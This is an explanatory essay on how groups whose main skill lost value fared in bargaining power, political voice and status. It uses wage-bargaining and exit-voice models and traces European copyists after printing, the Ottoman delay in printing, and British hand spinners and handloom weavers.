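# What happened to the political power of groups whose main skill lost its value

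## Skill, bargaining power, voice and status

Skill devaluation is a fall in what a skill earns because buyers can get the same result more cheaply without it. The cause is usually a machine, such as a power loom that replaces home weavers or an automatic exchange that replaces the operators who connected calls by hand. A new institution can have the same effect, as when a government raises a conscript army and no longer needs its hereditary warriors. People who have lived by the skill, perhaps for generations, then lose income. But the skill was often also why employers negotiated with them, officials listened to them and neighbours thought well of them, so they may lose bargaining power, political voice and status too.

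Power here covers three separate things. Bargaining power is a group's ability to get better terms from employers or customers by withholding its work, and it shows in wages and strikes won. Voice is a group's ability to make the state hear and act on its demands, by vote, petition, organisation or protest, and it shows in the laws that a parliament passes or refuses. Status is the respect and rank that others grant a group, and it shows in titles, precedence and who enters the trade, including whether established families still put their sons into it.

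Bargaining power, voice and status need not move together. Acemoglu and Johnson's *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024) notes that fewer than 10 per cent of British men could vote before 1832, so a craftsman of the period might command good wages but have almost no formal voice. A group's status can also fall before its income does, or persist after its income has fallen.

### The replacement-cost cap

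Replacement cost is what an employer would have to spend to get the work done without the group, whether by machine, by newcomers or by a supplier abroad. It caps what the group can demand, because an employer who faces a higher demand will pay for the replacement instead. At the other end, workers who can earn more elsewhere will leave. Any wage between those two limits leaves both sides better off than no deal, and a simple formula divides the gap:

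wage = outside earnings + bargaining share × (replacement cost − outside earnings)

The bargaining share is the fraction of the gap that the workers win, from 0 to 1. It represents patience, unity and anything else that lets one side hold out longer than the other.

In a hypothetical example, a worker could earn 10 in unskilled work, and replacing that worker would cost the firm 30. If the two sides split the difference evenly, the wage is 10 + ½ × 20 = 20. If a machine can then do the job for 12, the same split gives a wage of 10 + ½ × 2 = 11. The skill premium, which is what the worker earns above the unskilled wage, falls from 10 to 1, even though the worker is as skilled and bargains as hard as before. If the cost of the machine drops below 10, no wage suits both sides and the job disappears.

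Workers can raise replacement cost by bargaining as a group. *There is power in general equilibrium* (2023) models a bargain between a firm and its whole workforce, in which a firm that fails to agree loses every worker, rather than just one, and has to rehire from scratch in the next period. But a machine that can replace them all removes most of the workers' advantage. If replacement cost is 30, a union that raises the workers' share of the gap from a half to three quarters raises the wage from 20 to 25. If it is 12, the same increase in share raises the wage from 11 to 11.50, and even taking the entire gap would raise it only to 12.

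The wage also depends on outside earnings. If a whole trade loses its work at once and its members crowd into the same few alternatives, pay there may fall. A fall from 10 to 8, for example, would bring the trade's wage down to 10 even if the replacement cost stayed at 12. A group with good alternatives loses its premium but can still earn a living.

A group may go on winning good terms for some years after a machine that can replace it goes on sale. The British economist J. R. Hicks pointed out in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that employers often cannot change their methods until existing machinery needs replacing, so the demand for labour reacts late.

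### When a small group can push its pay up

The classic account of a small group with strong bargaining power is Marshall's example of the plasterers in *Principles of Economics*. He supposed that plasterers go on strike while the rest of the building trade is willing to work. Fewer houses are built, so each sells for somewhat more, while bricks and carpentry cost no more than before. The most that builders can offer the plasterers is the price buyers will pay for a house minus the cost of everything except the plastering.

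Marshall gave four conditions under which that offer could rise a great deal:

- The product needs the group's work, and no good substitute is available at a moderate price.
- Buyers will pay much more for the product rather than go without it.
- The group's pay is a small part of the total cost. If plastering makes up 4 per cent of the cost of a house (an invented figure), a 50 per cent rise for plasterers makes the house only 2 per cent dearer.
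- Other suppliers have nowhere better to go. Bricklayers who face idleness will accept lower pay, which leaves more for the plasterers.

Under the last condition, one group of workers gains at the expense of another. Marshall also saw weaknesses in the plasterers' position. Builders can leave out the plaster or find people outside the trade who do the work tolerably well, and customers can decide they want less plasterwork.

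Hicks turned the four conditions into algebra and found that one of them does not always hold. His formula gives λ, the percentage of a group's jobs that disappear when its pay rises by 1 per cent:

λ = [σ(η + e) + κe(η − σ)] / [η + e − κ(η − σ)]

Here σ measures how easily employers can substitute other inputs for the group, η how strongly buyers react to the price of the product, e how readily the supply of other inputs responds to their price, and κ the group's share of total cost. A low λ means a strong group. λ always rises with σ, η and e, as Marshall thought, but a small κ protects the group only if buyers can switch more easily than employers (η is greater than σ), and harms it if employers can switch more easily.

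If e is 1, η is 2 and σ is 0.5, a group that accounts for a tenth of total cost loses about 0.6 per cent of its jobs for each 1 per cent rise in pay, while a group that accounts for half of the cost loses 1 per cent. If the values of η and σ are swapped, the small group loses 1.7 per cent and the large one still loses 1 per cent. A new machine in effect raises σ, so a small craft inside a large industry, which looks so strong in Marshall's example, may weaken the most once a machine can do its work.

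In Hicks's account, employers facing a strike compare the cost of a stoppage (lost profits, broken contracts, disappointed customers) with the cost of giving in, which depends on how long the settlement will last and how far it will cut into profits. Unions therefore do best when trade is good. But winning a strike is not always a sign of power, because employers who can easily find substitutes for workers may concede more readily, since they can soon employ fewer of the people whose pay they have just raised. Hicks found it natural that the British engineering unions, which faced constant technical change, worried more about restricting automatic machines than about wages.

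### Exit and voice

Governments do not employ most of the people they govern, so a group's relation to the state needs its own explanation. The usual terms come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with a firm, an organisation or a government can leave (exit) or stay and press for improvement (voice). For a group whose skill is losing value, exit means changing trades or moving elsewhere. Hirschman thought that exit and voice tend to work against each other, because there is less pressure for improvement when unhappy people can easily leave.

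Clark, Golder and Golder (2017), in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, modelled the idea as a game. A government takes a benefit worth 1 from a citizen, for example by raising a tax. The citizen can leave and get E, protest at a cost c, or accept the loss and get 0. If the citizen protests, the government either returns the benefit or ignores the protest, in which case the citizen chooses again between leaving and staying. The government gains L if the citizen stays. It returns the benefit only if L is greater than 1, so that it values keeping the citizen more than the benefit, and E is greater than 0, so that the citizen's threat to leave is credible.

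Suppose that the citizen's loyalty is worth 1.5 to the government (L), leaving is worth 0.3 to the citizen (E), and protesting reduces the citizen's payoff by 0.2 (c). Protest works, and the citizen ends up with 0.8. If L drops to 0.8, the government would ignore a protest, so the citizen leaves without protesting and gets 0.3. If L stays at 1.5 but E drops to 0, the citizen stays, keeps quiet and gets nothing. Skill devaluation can lower both L and E. Clark and colleagues observe that skilled workers usually have better exits than unskilled ones because they can change careers more easily, but a skill that has lost its value everywhere doesn't help a worker leave. L can fall because a state that relied on the group's work, or on taxing it, now has less reason to keep the group content.

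Schoppa, in *Taking Voice Seriously*, objects that the game leaves out a central part of politics because Clark and colleagues assume that citizens have already solved the problem of acting together. Schoppa argues that people organise partly because they cannot leave. In an example taken from the political scientist Luis Medina, a dictator wonders whether it is safe to multiply water charges by five. Nobody can do without water, so such a rise can drive a quiet population to revolt. Governments also learn from early protest that they have gone too far. Schoppa therefore expects governments to respond when leaving is easy and when it is impossible, with the worst results in between.

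This conclusion rests on reasoning rather than measurement, but it matters for displaced workers because it reverses the game's prediction. A trade whose members all live in one valley and have no other work may get more from the state than a scattered trade whose members have mediocre alternatives.

A group's silence is hard to interpret, because the group may already have what it wants or may have given up. Schoppa repeats Clark and colleagues' example of the Wallenberg family, which controlled 40 per cent of the Swedish stock market. Swedish governments, including Social Democratic ones, kept taxes on invested capital low without any protest from the family, because they knew it could move its money abroad.

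### Power that does not come from the skill

The Wallenbergs' power came from property, which can keep its value when a craft loses its own. A master who owns the workshop is therefore in a different position from a journeyman with the same skill. Votes are another source of power, because a ballot counts the same whatever the voter earns. To benefit, a group must have the legal right to vote and be large enough or well enough placed for a party to want its support.

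Organisation can also outlast the conditions that produced it. Hicks listed union funds, members' savings, credit from shopkeepers and money from well-wishers among the things that let strikers hold out. The last two are practical forms of public sympathy. An organised group can also make its members more expensive to lay off. In the model of *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), displaced workers who can bargain for severance reduce what the firm saves by automating, so the firm automates less. Such a deal does not address the sales that rival firms lose when automation reduces demand, because those firms take no part in the bargaining.

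The law can weaken or strengthen workers' bargaining power. Acemoglu and Johnson stress that the British state prevented workers from organising during early industrialisation. But Hicks thought that compulsory arbitration, in which the state imposes a settlement, tended to favour unions. A state can easily coerce a few employers who have property to lose, while jailing strikers only prolongs the stoppage.

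A group whose skill has lost its value can still cause disorder, for example by burning barns. *5 Society* (2017), a set of lecture slides on the sources of citizens' power, traces exit to material power and voice to the ability to mobilise people, sometimes with violence.

Few of these sources are wholly independent of the skill. Union dues come out of wages, and Hicks noted that funds run lower when trade is bad. So a group in decline may rely for a while on an organisation it built in better times. How it fares after that depends largely on whether it can use the organisation to secure something more durable, such as a pension or a statute, before the money runs out.

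In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that AI could lead people to lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step. As part of this, they expect unions to lose leverage once employers have AI alternatives. They also point out that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, whereas AI may compete with people across nearly all cognitive work. In terms of the wage formula, a loom lowers replacement cost for weavers but leaves most other trades unaffected. A general substitute lowers both replacement cost and outside earnings, so the highest and lowest wages a worker could bargain for both fall. No society has been through that, but many single groups have lost the value of their main skill. What became of them is the nearest available evidence on whether people keep political power when others no longer need their work.

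### Which cases people remember

That evidence comes from a skewed sample. Groups that rioted, petitioned or went hungry appear in trial records, newspaper reports and parliamentary inquiries, while those that changed trades in time left far fewer records, so historians have less to say about them. A list of famous cases therefore overrepresents ruin and protest.

Conflict over machinery can fade quickly, as it did in English cotton spinning. Acemoglu and Johnson quote the historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond, who found that workers made no further attempts to stop spinning machinery after the riots of 1779. Expanding trade soon absorbed the displaced workers, many of them into weaving. Many economists of the time saw the spinners find other work and wrongly concluded that machinery would be just as painless in every other trade.

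## Copyists after printing, 1450 to 1800

Printing took over most of the work of Europe's book copyists within about a generation, and the copyists left almost no record of protest. Little evidence supports the best-known story of their resistance, that they kept the press out of Paris for two decades.

### Who copied books

Many kinds of people wrote books by hand in 1450, and most of them did not depend on it for a living. Monks copied partly as an act of devotion. *Histoire de l'imprimerie* (Deloignon 2024) describes how the Observant movement, which called religious houses back to a stricter life, treated copying as a spiritual exercise like reading aloud. Students copied textbooks for their own use. At Paris, Oxford and Bologna they could rent a popular text one section at a time, so several could copy the same book at once. Notaries wrote all day, but their clients paid for documents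 with legal force, which a press could not supply.

Only commercial scribes lived by copying alone. They clustered in "book streets" near big churches and universities, where a customer ordered a book and the bookseller divided the job among a scribe, an illuminator and a binder. The art-history site Smarthistory describes one of their advertisements, a sheet of sample scripts that Herman Strepel of Münster made around 1447, with each script's name in gold. The work did not make them rich. One scribe ended a Dutch chronicle by vowing never to make another book for so little money. If that complaint was typical, the skill earned little extra pay even before the press arrived.

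### What the manuscript counts show

The number of copyists is unknown, but historians can count the manuscripts that scribes dated. The book historian Paul Needham, quoted in History of Information's *From About 1440-1470 the Production of Manuscript Books Increased*, gives five-year totals from about 10,400 dated fifteenth-century manuscripts. The total rose from 361 in 1426–30 to 688 in 1446–50 and peaked at 1,035 in 1466–70. Over the next four periods it fell to 800, 531, 389 and 309, so the total for 1486–90 was lower than that for 1426–30.

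Hand copying grew for about twenty years alongside the press. Gutenberg began printing in Mainz around 1450, but only about 325 to 350 editions printed in Europe before 1470 survive. Printers added more than 400 in the next two years and nearly 800 in the two after that, as the number of new manuscripts began to fall. A boy who started copying at fifteen in 1460 joined a growing trade, but its output had roughly halved by the time he was thirty-five.

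Needham takes the crossing curves of handwritten and printed book production as unusually good evidence of cause and effect, and the timing supports him. The Swiss National Museum's *Book Printing in Europe* (2017) reports that the volume of printed books overtook that of handwritten ones in the German Empire in 1469.

The counts of dated manuscripts are much weaker evidence of what happened to the scribes. They include only manuscripts that scribes chose to date, about 200 a year for the whole of Europe even at the peak, while the Swiss museum puts production in the German Empire alone at 15,000 to 20,000 a year. A change in how often scribes dated their work would change the counts even if production stayed the same. The counts also include unpaid work. About 250 handwritten copies survive of one Latin-German dictionary, the *Vocabularius Ex quo*, and many were made by students for their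 own use. When nearly four dozen printed editions appeared, students no longer had to copy the dictionary, and no scribe lost a fee as a result. The fall in manuscripts therefore probably overstates the fall in paid employment. The counts also leave out letters, accounts and contracts, so a scribe who moved from books to office work disappears from them.

### Genoa and Paris

Theodore Low De Vinne, a nineteenth-century American printer who wrote a history of the invention of printing, found only one complaint by copyists against printers, from Genoa. But another American printer, Daniel Berkeley Updike, wrote that copyists were strong enough to keep the press out of Paris for fully twenty years. His chapter *Industrial Conditions of the Past and their Relation to the Printer's Problem*, reproduced on the website C82, relies on the French writer Mellottée, who described a "frightful struggle"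 and put the number of full-time copyists in 1470 at 6,000. *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2010) repeats the claim of a twenty-year delay without giving a source.

Judging by the dates, copyists in Paris could have delayed printing there by a few years at most, not twenty, and they may not have delayed it at all. The first press in Paris opened in 1470, twenty years after Gutenberg's, but for much of that time few people outside a handful of German towns knew how to print. According to EHNE, an online encyclopedia of European history, the craft spread faster after troops sacked Mainz in 1462 and printing workers left the city. The first press outside the German-speaking lands opened in 1465 at Subiaco, near Rome. Venice, which would soon print more books than any other city, had no press until 1469.

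Mellottée's figure of 6,000 copyists also looks high. If each finished only three books a year, they would have matched the output of the whole German Empire. Updike himself saw no abrupt transition, although Mellottée thought that the copyists had all but vanished within a few years.

Copyists may still have opposed the first press in France. The University of Paris licensed copyists and approved the sale of their manuscripts, largely because they made so many mistakes. Johann Heynlin, a former rector of the Sorbonne, one of the university's colleges, was so worried about their carelessness that he and his colleague Guillaume Fichet brought in printers from Germany. In Updike's account, associations of writers and copyists put up considerable opposition to the plan, but it went ahead. The historian Rudolf Hirsch, quoted in History of Information's *Heynlin & Fichet Establish the First Press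 in France*, calls the result a private press, whose two founders probably chose the texts and presumably covered any losses. If the copyists did protest, it was against members of the university that regulated them. Four years later Louis XI applied the old rules for scribes to printers, who took over the copyists' place under the university.

De Vinne's finding and a weaker version of Updike's can therefore both be true. Some copyists objected, but there is no evidence that they stopped anyone. *Why were there no riots of the scribes?*, a 1997 article by the historian Uwe Neddermeyer, argues that most scribes had a church, a monastery or a patron to keep them, and that print gave them more interesting things to do, according to a student's summary on UBC Blogs. That explains the calm in the monasteries better than in the book streets, where scribes had no such security. Those scribes may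 have stayed calm because they could find other work.

### Two defenders of the pen

The two most famous attacks on printing came from men who did not make their living by selling copies. Filippo de Strata, who wrote that "the pen is a virgin" but "the printing press is a whore," was a Dominican friar from a wealthy family. He copied and translated in a convent on the Venetian island of Murano. In 1473 or 1474 he asked the doge, Nicolò Marcello, to ban printing from Venice, and he returned to the subject in a poem about twenty years later.

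Alexander Lee's *The war against printing*, in Engelsberg Ideas, describes de Strata's complaint in detail. De Strata accused printers of coming to Italy to put scribes out of a job, but most of his anger was about rank. He saw printers as foreign, plebeian and drunk, and objected that they sold books to anyone. He thought people who could barely speak Italian would believe themselves fit to teach Latin, and the ignorant would interpret the Bible without a priest. In his view, the high price of manuscripts had kept learning in the right hands. He also complained, with some justice, that printed books were full of errors, though Heynlin had turned to printing because copyists were careless.

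The doge did not ban printing. Venice had already supported it in 1469 by giving Johannes of Speyer, an immigrant from Mainz, a five-year monopoly on printing in the city. Primary Sources on Copyright, an archive of historical documents, notes that Venice had used such monopolies since the fourteenth century to reward immigrants who brought new skills. A government with that policy stood to gain much from printers, and scribes posed little threat to it. By 1500 Venetian presses had published more than 4,000 editions.

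Johannes Trithemius, a Benedictine abbot, made a gentler case in *De laude scriptorum* ("In Praise of Scribes"), which urged monks to keep copying by hand. According to History of Information's *Trithemius Favors Vellum over Paper for Long Term Information Storage*, he also used printed books to expand his abbey's library and had the treatise itself printed in 1494, and thirty printed editions of his own writings appeared before the century ended. Monks who copied as a discipline lost nothing when book prices fell. Trithemius could therefore defend the status of copying after its market value had gone, but commercial scribes could not make a living from that status.

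### Where the copyists went

Many scribes moved into printing shops, according to Smarthistory. The move was risky, because a printer had to pay for type, paper and labour before selling any copies. Of the hundred or so printing houses that had worked in Venice by 1490, only 23 were active in the following decade. Zacharias Callierges, a Cretan scribe, became a printer, but his press failed and he went back to copying manuscripts. Lee points out that he could do so because customers went on commissioning manuscripts for decades. The duke and book collector Federico da Montefeltro preferred them for their beauty and value.

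Early printed books also needed handwork. Updike describes copyists filling in coloured initials and paragraph marks, and decorating first pages as they had done in manuscripts. Many stayed in the declining trade until they died, and nobody took their places. Others had to change occupation at once and became accountants or writing-masters, who taught handwriting. Much of the loss therefore fell on young people who would once have entered the trade.

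Harold Love found that subversive writings in England mostly circulated in handwritten copies long after printing arrived, because print was easier for the authorities to control (cited in Coşgel and colleagues). Smarthistory's account is therefore too narrow when it says that by the sixteenth century scribes wrote only large choir books, which did not fit on a press, and luxury copies for rich clients. Luxury manuscripts did remain very important to the upper classes (Classen 2024). But secret and luxury copying supported a much smaller trade than textbooks had.

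Administration was the larger source of work for people who could write, and printing created some of that work. Churches sold indulgences, certificates that reduced the punishment due for sins. These were printed in huge numbers with blanks for the buyer's name and the date, which someone had to fill in. Stallybrass argues that this called for new kinds of scribes, who did not need to know how to copy a Latin Bible. Demand for people who could write was growing even as fewer were needed to copy books.

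It is harder to say whether the ability to write became more valuable. Stallybrass's evidence concerns the amount of work, not the pay, and filling in a form takes less skill than copying a Bible. Every pupil a writing-master taught could also become a competitor. But copyists had a general skill. In terms of the wage formula, printing cut the replacement cost of a copied book, but it did not destroy what a literate person could earn elsewhere, and may have raised it. This would help to explain why so few copyists protested.

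As a group, though, copyists lost their bargaining power. It passed to typesetters and other printing workers, who by 1539 could stop the presses of Lyons by striking.

### The Ottoman Empire

Ottoman copyists kept their work for much longer. Jewish printers opened a press in Istanbul in 1493, and Armenians followed in the 1560s. But nobody in the city printed Turkish books in Arabic script until the late 1720s, when İbrahim Müteferrika, a Transylvanian convert to Islam, did so with the sultan's permission. A common explanation for the delay is that the sultans had banned printing, perhaps to protect the scribes.

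Coşgel and colleagues give a different reason for a ban, one in which copyists hardly matter. A ruler collects more tax if his subjects believe that he has a right to it. In the Ottoman Empire much of that belief came from the ulema, the religious scholars who served as judges, teachers and legal advisers. Their authority depended on passing on knowledge in person, and cheap books would have let people learn without them. Printing could therefore make society richer and still leave the sultan poorer:

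ruler's revenue = β₀S₀ × θe^(γθ)

S₀ is the surplus that society produces without the new technology, and β₀ is the share of it that the ruler can collect. The ruler chooses θ, the extent to which people may use the technology, from 1 (not at all) up to θ* (the most productive use). The effect on his legitimacy is γ, which is negative if the technology undermines the people who vouch for him. Revenue rises with θ only as long as 1 + γθ is positive, which leaves three possible policies. Suppose, with invented figures, that printing could double the surplus, so that θ* is 2:

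- If γ is −0.25, full use brings the ruler 56 per cent more than a ban, and he allows it.
- If γ is −0.8, full use brings him 10 per cent less than a ban, but limited use (θ = −1/γ = 1.25) brings 2 per cent more, so he permits some kinds of printing and forbids others.
- If γ is −1.2, full use brings him 40 per cent less, no limited use does any better than a ban, and he forbids printing altogether.

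In this account, European kings allowed printing because they had relied less on the Church for legitimacy since the late thirteenth century, and because universities had ended its control of book production. A ban would also have been expensive to enforce where printers could move to a neighbouring state. The sultans were willing to adopt other new technology, such as firearms, which they took up within decades because guns strengthened the soldiers who helped them collect taxes. By the 1720s corruption had damaged the reputation of the ulema, and provincial notables had become another source of support, so the sultan had less to lose by allowing the press.

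The Ottoman sultans may never have banned printing. The usual story is that Bayezid II threatened printers with death in the 1480s and that Selim I renewed the decree in 1515. Sabev (2025), in *The Müteferrika Press*, traces this story to André Thevet, a French priest who visited the empire in 1549, and reports that nobody has found archival evidence for it. Schwartz (2017), in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, treats the story as a rumour that began in early modern Europe, that Ottoman writers picked up in the nineteenth century, and that twentieth-century historians came to state as fact.

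Coşgel and colleagues concede that the decree is doubtful, but argue that some severe restriction must have existed, because the sultan's permission of 1727 reads as though he was lifting one. Two earlier accounts give them some support. Pierre Belon, a French naturalist who was in Istanbul in the 1540s, reported that Jewish printers could not use Arabic type, and a Jewish book collector wrote in 1634 that nobody printed in it "because the Turks do not want it". But Christians in Aleppo printed in Arabic type from 1706 to 1711, two decades before Müteferrika, and in 1588 Murad III ordered his officials to protect two European merchants who imported printed Arabic books. An informal restriction, unevenly applied, fits this evidence better than a general ban.

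The ulema's role is also less clear than the model requires. *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition* (Başaran 2023) shows that the legal opinion approving Müteferrika's press excluded books on Islamic law, theology, the traditions of the Prophet and the interpretation of the Qur'an. That looks like the model's middle case. But the same opinion appointed three judges to check the printed texts and a sheikh to oversee the proofreading, and members of the ulema revived the press more than once after Müteferrika's death. The people with the most to lose from printing are unlikely to have done that, though they may have preferred to control a press they could no longer prevent.

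The evidence that Ottoman copyists had political influence of their own comes mostly from European visitors, who disagreed about why printing was delayed. In 1668 the English writer Paul Rycaut blamed the rulers' fear of learning and their concern for the scribes' livelihood. Count Marsigli, who visited Istanbul in 1679–80, denied that printing was prohibited and mentioned only the scribes. The Venetian envoy Giovanni Battista Donado rejected both explanations in 1688 and wrote that the Turks feared Christian contact would profane their texts. The most specific report dates from 1747, when Baron Petrasch wrote that scribes and scholars had defeated a plan for a press under Mehmed IV, who reigned from 1648 to 1687. If that is true, Ottoman copyists helped stop a press, which copyists in Paris did not do. But Petrasch attributed his account to unnamed Turkish writings, and the manuscript expert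 Jan Just Witkam, quoted by Sabev, dismisses such accounts as "stories".

Weak demand probably mattered more than the scribes did. In the 1590s the Medici press in Rome printed three Arabic works by Muslim scholars, and an eighteenth-century inventory still listed 3,906 unsold copies. The French orientalist Antoine Galland saw one of the three, Avicenna's *Canon of Medicine*, in an Istanbul bookshop in the 1670s. The bookseller could not sell it, although he sold handwritten copies at much higher prices. Many readers distrusted foreign editions, which often contained errors, and valued handwriting for its connection with the Qur'an. They did not see a printed book as a cheaper substitute for a manuscript, so the press did not devalue the copyist's skill.

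Events after 1727 support this view. Although they had official permission, Müteferrika and his successors published only 33 books by the end of the century. Restrictions on subjects and printers were part of the reason, but a large unmet demand would surely have produced more. Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution* dates the real beginning of Turkish and Arabic printing in the empire to the nineteenth century. Başaran shows that calligraphers were by then working in the Imperial Press, where they helped make printed books attractive to people used to manuscripts. When the state finally authorised a printed Qur'an in 1874, the printers used lithography, which imitated handwriting better than type could.

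## British hand spinners and handloom weavers, 1770 to 1850

When machines took over spinning in Britain after 1770, the women who had spun yarn by hand had fewer alternatives than Europe's copyists, who could sell their ability to write elsewhere once printers took over book production. The spinners left little trace in politics. The handloom weavers, who turned yarn into cloth, prospered from machine spinning for a generation. When their pay collapsed, they petitioned Parliament, went on strike and broke looms for more than thirty years.

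### The spinners

Spinning turns loose fibres of wool, flax or cotton into yarn. Before spinning machines, women and children did most of it at home, for merchants who supplied the fibre and paid by weight. Schneider, in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, estimates that about 700,000 people, or 8 per cent of the British population, worked as spinners around 1770. Humphries and Schneider, in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, had earlier estimated 1.18 to 1.38 million. Even at 700,000, spinning was probably the largest occupation outside farming.

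Historians agree that hand spinners were poor, but disagree about whether their time was expensive enough to give inventors a reason to replace it. Humphries and Schneider gathered more than 2,500 wage observations and found that most spinners made 3 or 4 pence a day, with no surge before the first machines. Robert Allen's figure of 8 pence is for a good spinner working full time, as Allen (2018) explains in *Spinning their Wheels*. He assumes that the typical spinner worked 40 per cent of full time and took home 3.2 pence, but he still thinks that spinners' time was expensive enough to encourage invention. In *Losing the Thread*, Humphries and Schneider argue that merchants who paid by weight did not care how long the work took, and that the rate per pound did not rise in a way that would explain the machines.

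The dispute bears on how much bargaining power the spinners had to lose. Allen describes many merchants competing for the same women. He cites Daniel Defoe's report from the 1720s that farmers' wives could not find dairymaids because spinning paid so much better. Humphries and Schneider point to Suffolk, where the leading yarn merchants met every year to set a common rate per pound. A woman working alone in a village could hardly bargain with men who had already agreed on the price. Some spinners made up for low rates by keeping part of the fibre.

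Machines then cut the labour needed to spin yarn far below what a hand spinner could match. Acemoglu and Johnson report that 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours to spin in the early 1700s, 2,000 hours on the spinning mule of 1780 and 300 hours on the improved mules of about 1795. Wool and flax spinning were mechanised later. The new factories hired few of the people they displaced. According to Schneider, they employed less than 1 per cent of the population in 1851, and more than half of those workers were men and boys.

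To find out what happened to the rest, Schneider compared a traveller's surveys from about 1770 with the answers that 1,563 parishes gave to a government inquiry into poor relief in 1834. By then, 14 per cent of the parishes had no work for women and another 34 per cent had little or irregular work. All the places that appear in both sources had work for women around 1770, but half had only little or irregular work in 1834. Farms were also hiring fewer women, so the loss of spinning does not explain the whole change, but several parishes mentioned it without being asked.

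Growing trade created weaving work in Lancashire for many of the cotton spinners displaced there. It helped women in Suffolk and Oxfordshire much less, since they had also lost their spinning work but lived 150 miles from the mills.

The spinners' political record is short. Crowds broke spinning machines in the 1770s, and in 1780 a parliamentary committee investigated distress in Lancashire. Cotton spinners told the committee that the poor owned the jennies, small machines that fitted in a cottage, while the rich owned most of the patent machines. A booklet published that year proposed taxing the machines. Humphries and Schneider say the government did nothing, and add that the machines were already creating more work for male weavers.

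Women had no vote, and spinners worked in separate homes, often between other jobs. When a wife lost her spinning work, people outside the family did not see her as unemployed. She became dependent on her husband, whose wage often could not support the household, so the parish had to help. Parliament therefore saw the spinners' loss mainly as a cost to ratepayers, and responded in 1834 with a new Poor Law that made relief harder to get.

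### The weavers' good years

Cheap yarn needed people to weave it. Acemoglu and Johnson count 108,000 handloom weavers in the cotton trade in 1788 and 184,000 in 1806. Most worked at home on yarn from a manufacturer, who paid by the piece and sold the cloth. Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, works out what they earned from the price of the cloth:

weekly income = (price of a piece − cost of its yarn − manufacturer's costs and income) × pieces woven per week

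A piece of standard printing cloth was 29 yards long and took about 88,000 picks, or passes of the shuttle across the loom. A good weaver made 100 picks a minute, but setting up and mending broken threads took about 35 per cent of the time, so the effective rate was 65 a minute. At that rate, a weaver would finish just over two pieces in a week of 47½ working hours.

From 1800 to 1814 the cloth sold for an average of 279 pence a piece. Allen calculates that it would have sold for 249 pence if weavers had earned no more than building labourers. The 30-pence difference implies a skill premium of a little over 60 pence a week. That premium is substantial, but too small to support Allen's summary that weavers in the golden age earned double or triple a labourer's pay. His summary can only describe the best years.

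Historians also date the golden age differently. Acemoglu and Johnson put it between about 1780 and 1800, when weavers reportedly earned 40 shillings for a four-day week. In Allen's cloth-price figures, weavers earned no more than labourers for part of that time, and their best years ran from the late 1790s until after the Napoleonic Wars. The choice of cloth explains some of the difference, because weavers were paid by the piece and some cloths paid far better than others.

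### A slow machine that paid

Allen argues that the weavers' high pay made it worth developing a power loom even though it was slower than a person. Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman, spent about £30,000 on power looms from the 1780s without producing a profitable one. William Horrocks of Stockport patented the first commercially successful one in 1803. It wove about 35 effective picks a minute, roughly half the speed of a good handloom weaver.

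Horrocks's loom could still compete because a factory ran it for 12 to 14 hours a day and hired women to mind it for less than a handloom weaver earned. It also depended on another invention of 1803, the dressing machine, which stiffened the lengthwise threads with flour paste before they went on the loom. A handloom weaver had to keep stopping to dress the threads by hand. With the threads already dressed, one worker and an assistant could mind two power looms.

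In Allen's model of a 100-loom mill, investors wanted a return of 10 to 15 per cent a year. At the cloth prices of 1800 to 1814, a loom with a dressing machine returned 15 per cent if it ran at 38 picks a minute. If weavers had earned only a labourer's wage, cloth would have been cheaper and the loom would have had to run at 64 picks a minute to earn the same return. Allen thinks few people would have paid to develop a loom that fast. Ulster's linen industry gives his argument some support. Irish wages were so low that weavers there still made linen by hand in the 1840s, although the cotton power loom needed only small changes to weave it. Power looms spread in Ulster in the 1850s, after famine and emigration had made labour scarcer.

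Engineers kept improving the power loom after factories adopted it. Its effective speed reached about 65 picks a minute within two decades, 76 with Richard Roberts's loom of 1822, 100 by 1836 and 200 by 1860. The handloom stayed at 65. By these figures, a worker with two power looms in the mid-1820s wove nearly four times as much in a week as a good handloom weaver. The historian David Landes, quoted by Acemoglu and Johnson, put the advantage as high as fifteen to one.

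### Pay fell before the power looms spread

The weavers are a standard example of workers ruined by a machine, but most of the fall in their pay came too early for that. Acemoglu and Johnson give these figures for the cotton trade:

| Year | Weekly earnings of handloom weavers | Handloom weavers | Power looms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 240 pence | 184,000 | almost none |
| 1820 | 99 pence | 240,000 | 14,150 |
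| 1830 | 75 pence | about 240,000 | at least 100,000 (in 1833) |

Handloom weavers' earnings fell by 59 per cent between 1806 and 1820, and by another 24 per cent in the next decade. If each power loom of 1820 ran at 65 picks a minute for 75 hours a week, together they could do the work of about 22,000 good handloom weavers, or roughly a tenth of the trade. Competition on that scale could have lowered the price of the coarser cloths, which power looms wove first, but it can hardly explain why weavers in general lost more than half their pay.

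The earnings figures are rough because weavers were paid by the piece and their output varied widely. Many of the figures also come from inquiries held because weavers had asked for help, so witnesses had a reason to exaggerate the hardship. But observers with no sympathy for the weavers described the same fall in earnings, and piece rates for muslin, a light cotton cloth, declined at Bolton after 1800.

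War and trade slumps explain some of the fall in weavers' pay. In a debate in May 1808, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the manufacturer Sir Robert Peel blamed the distress mainly on the closing of foreign markets. Another MP blamed the Orders in Council, Britain's own wartime restrictions on trade. They were probably right about 1808, but pay kept falling after the war ended in 1815. In estimates that Acemoglu and Johnson reproduce, the weekly earnings of a weaving family of six halved between 1814 and 1819.

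Easy entry into the trade fits the dates of the fall in weavers' pay better than machines do. Weaving took little money to start and was quick to learn, and the good years drew in thousands of people, including former spinners. Davies Giddy, an MP who opposed every plan to fix weavers' wages, told the Commons in 1808 that pay had once been too high and had attracted more people than the trade could support. This argument suited his wish for Parliament to do nothing, but the figures support it. The trade gained 56,000 weavers between 1806 and 1820, while their pay fell by more than half. If machines had been driving people out, the number of weavers should have fallen too.

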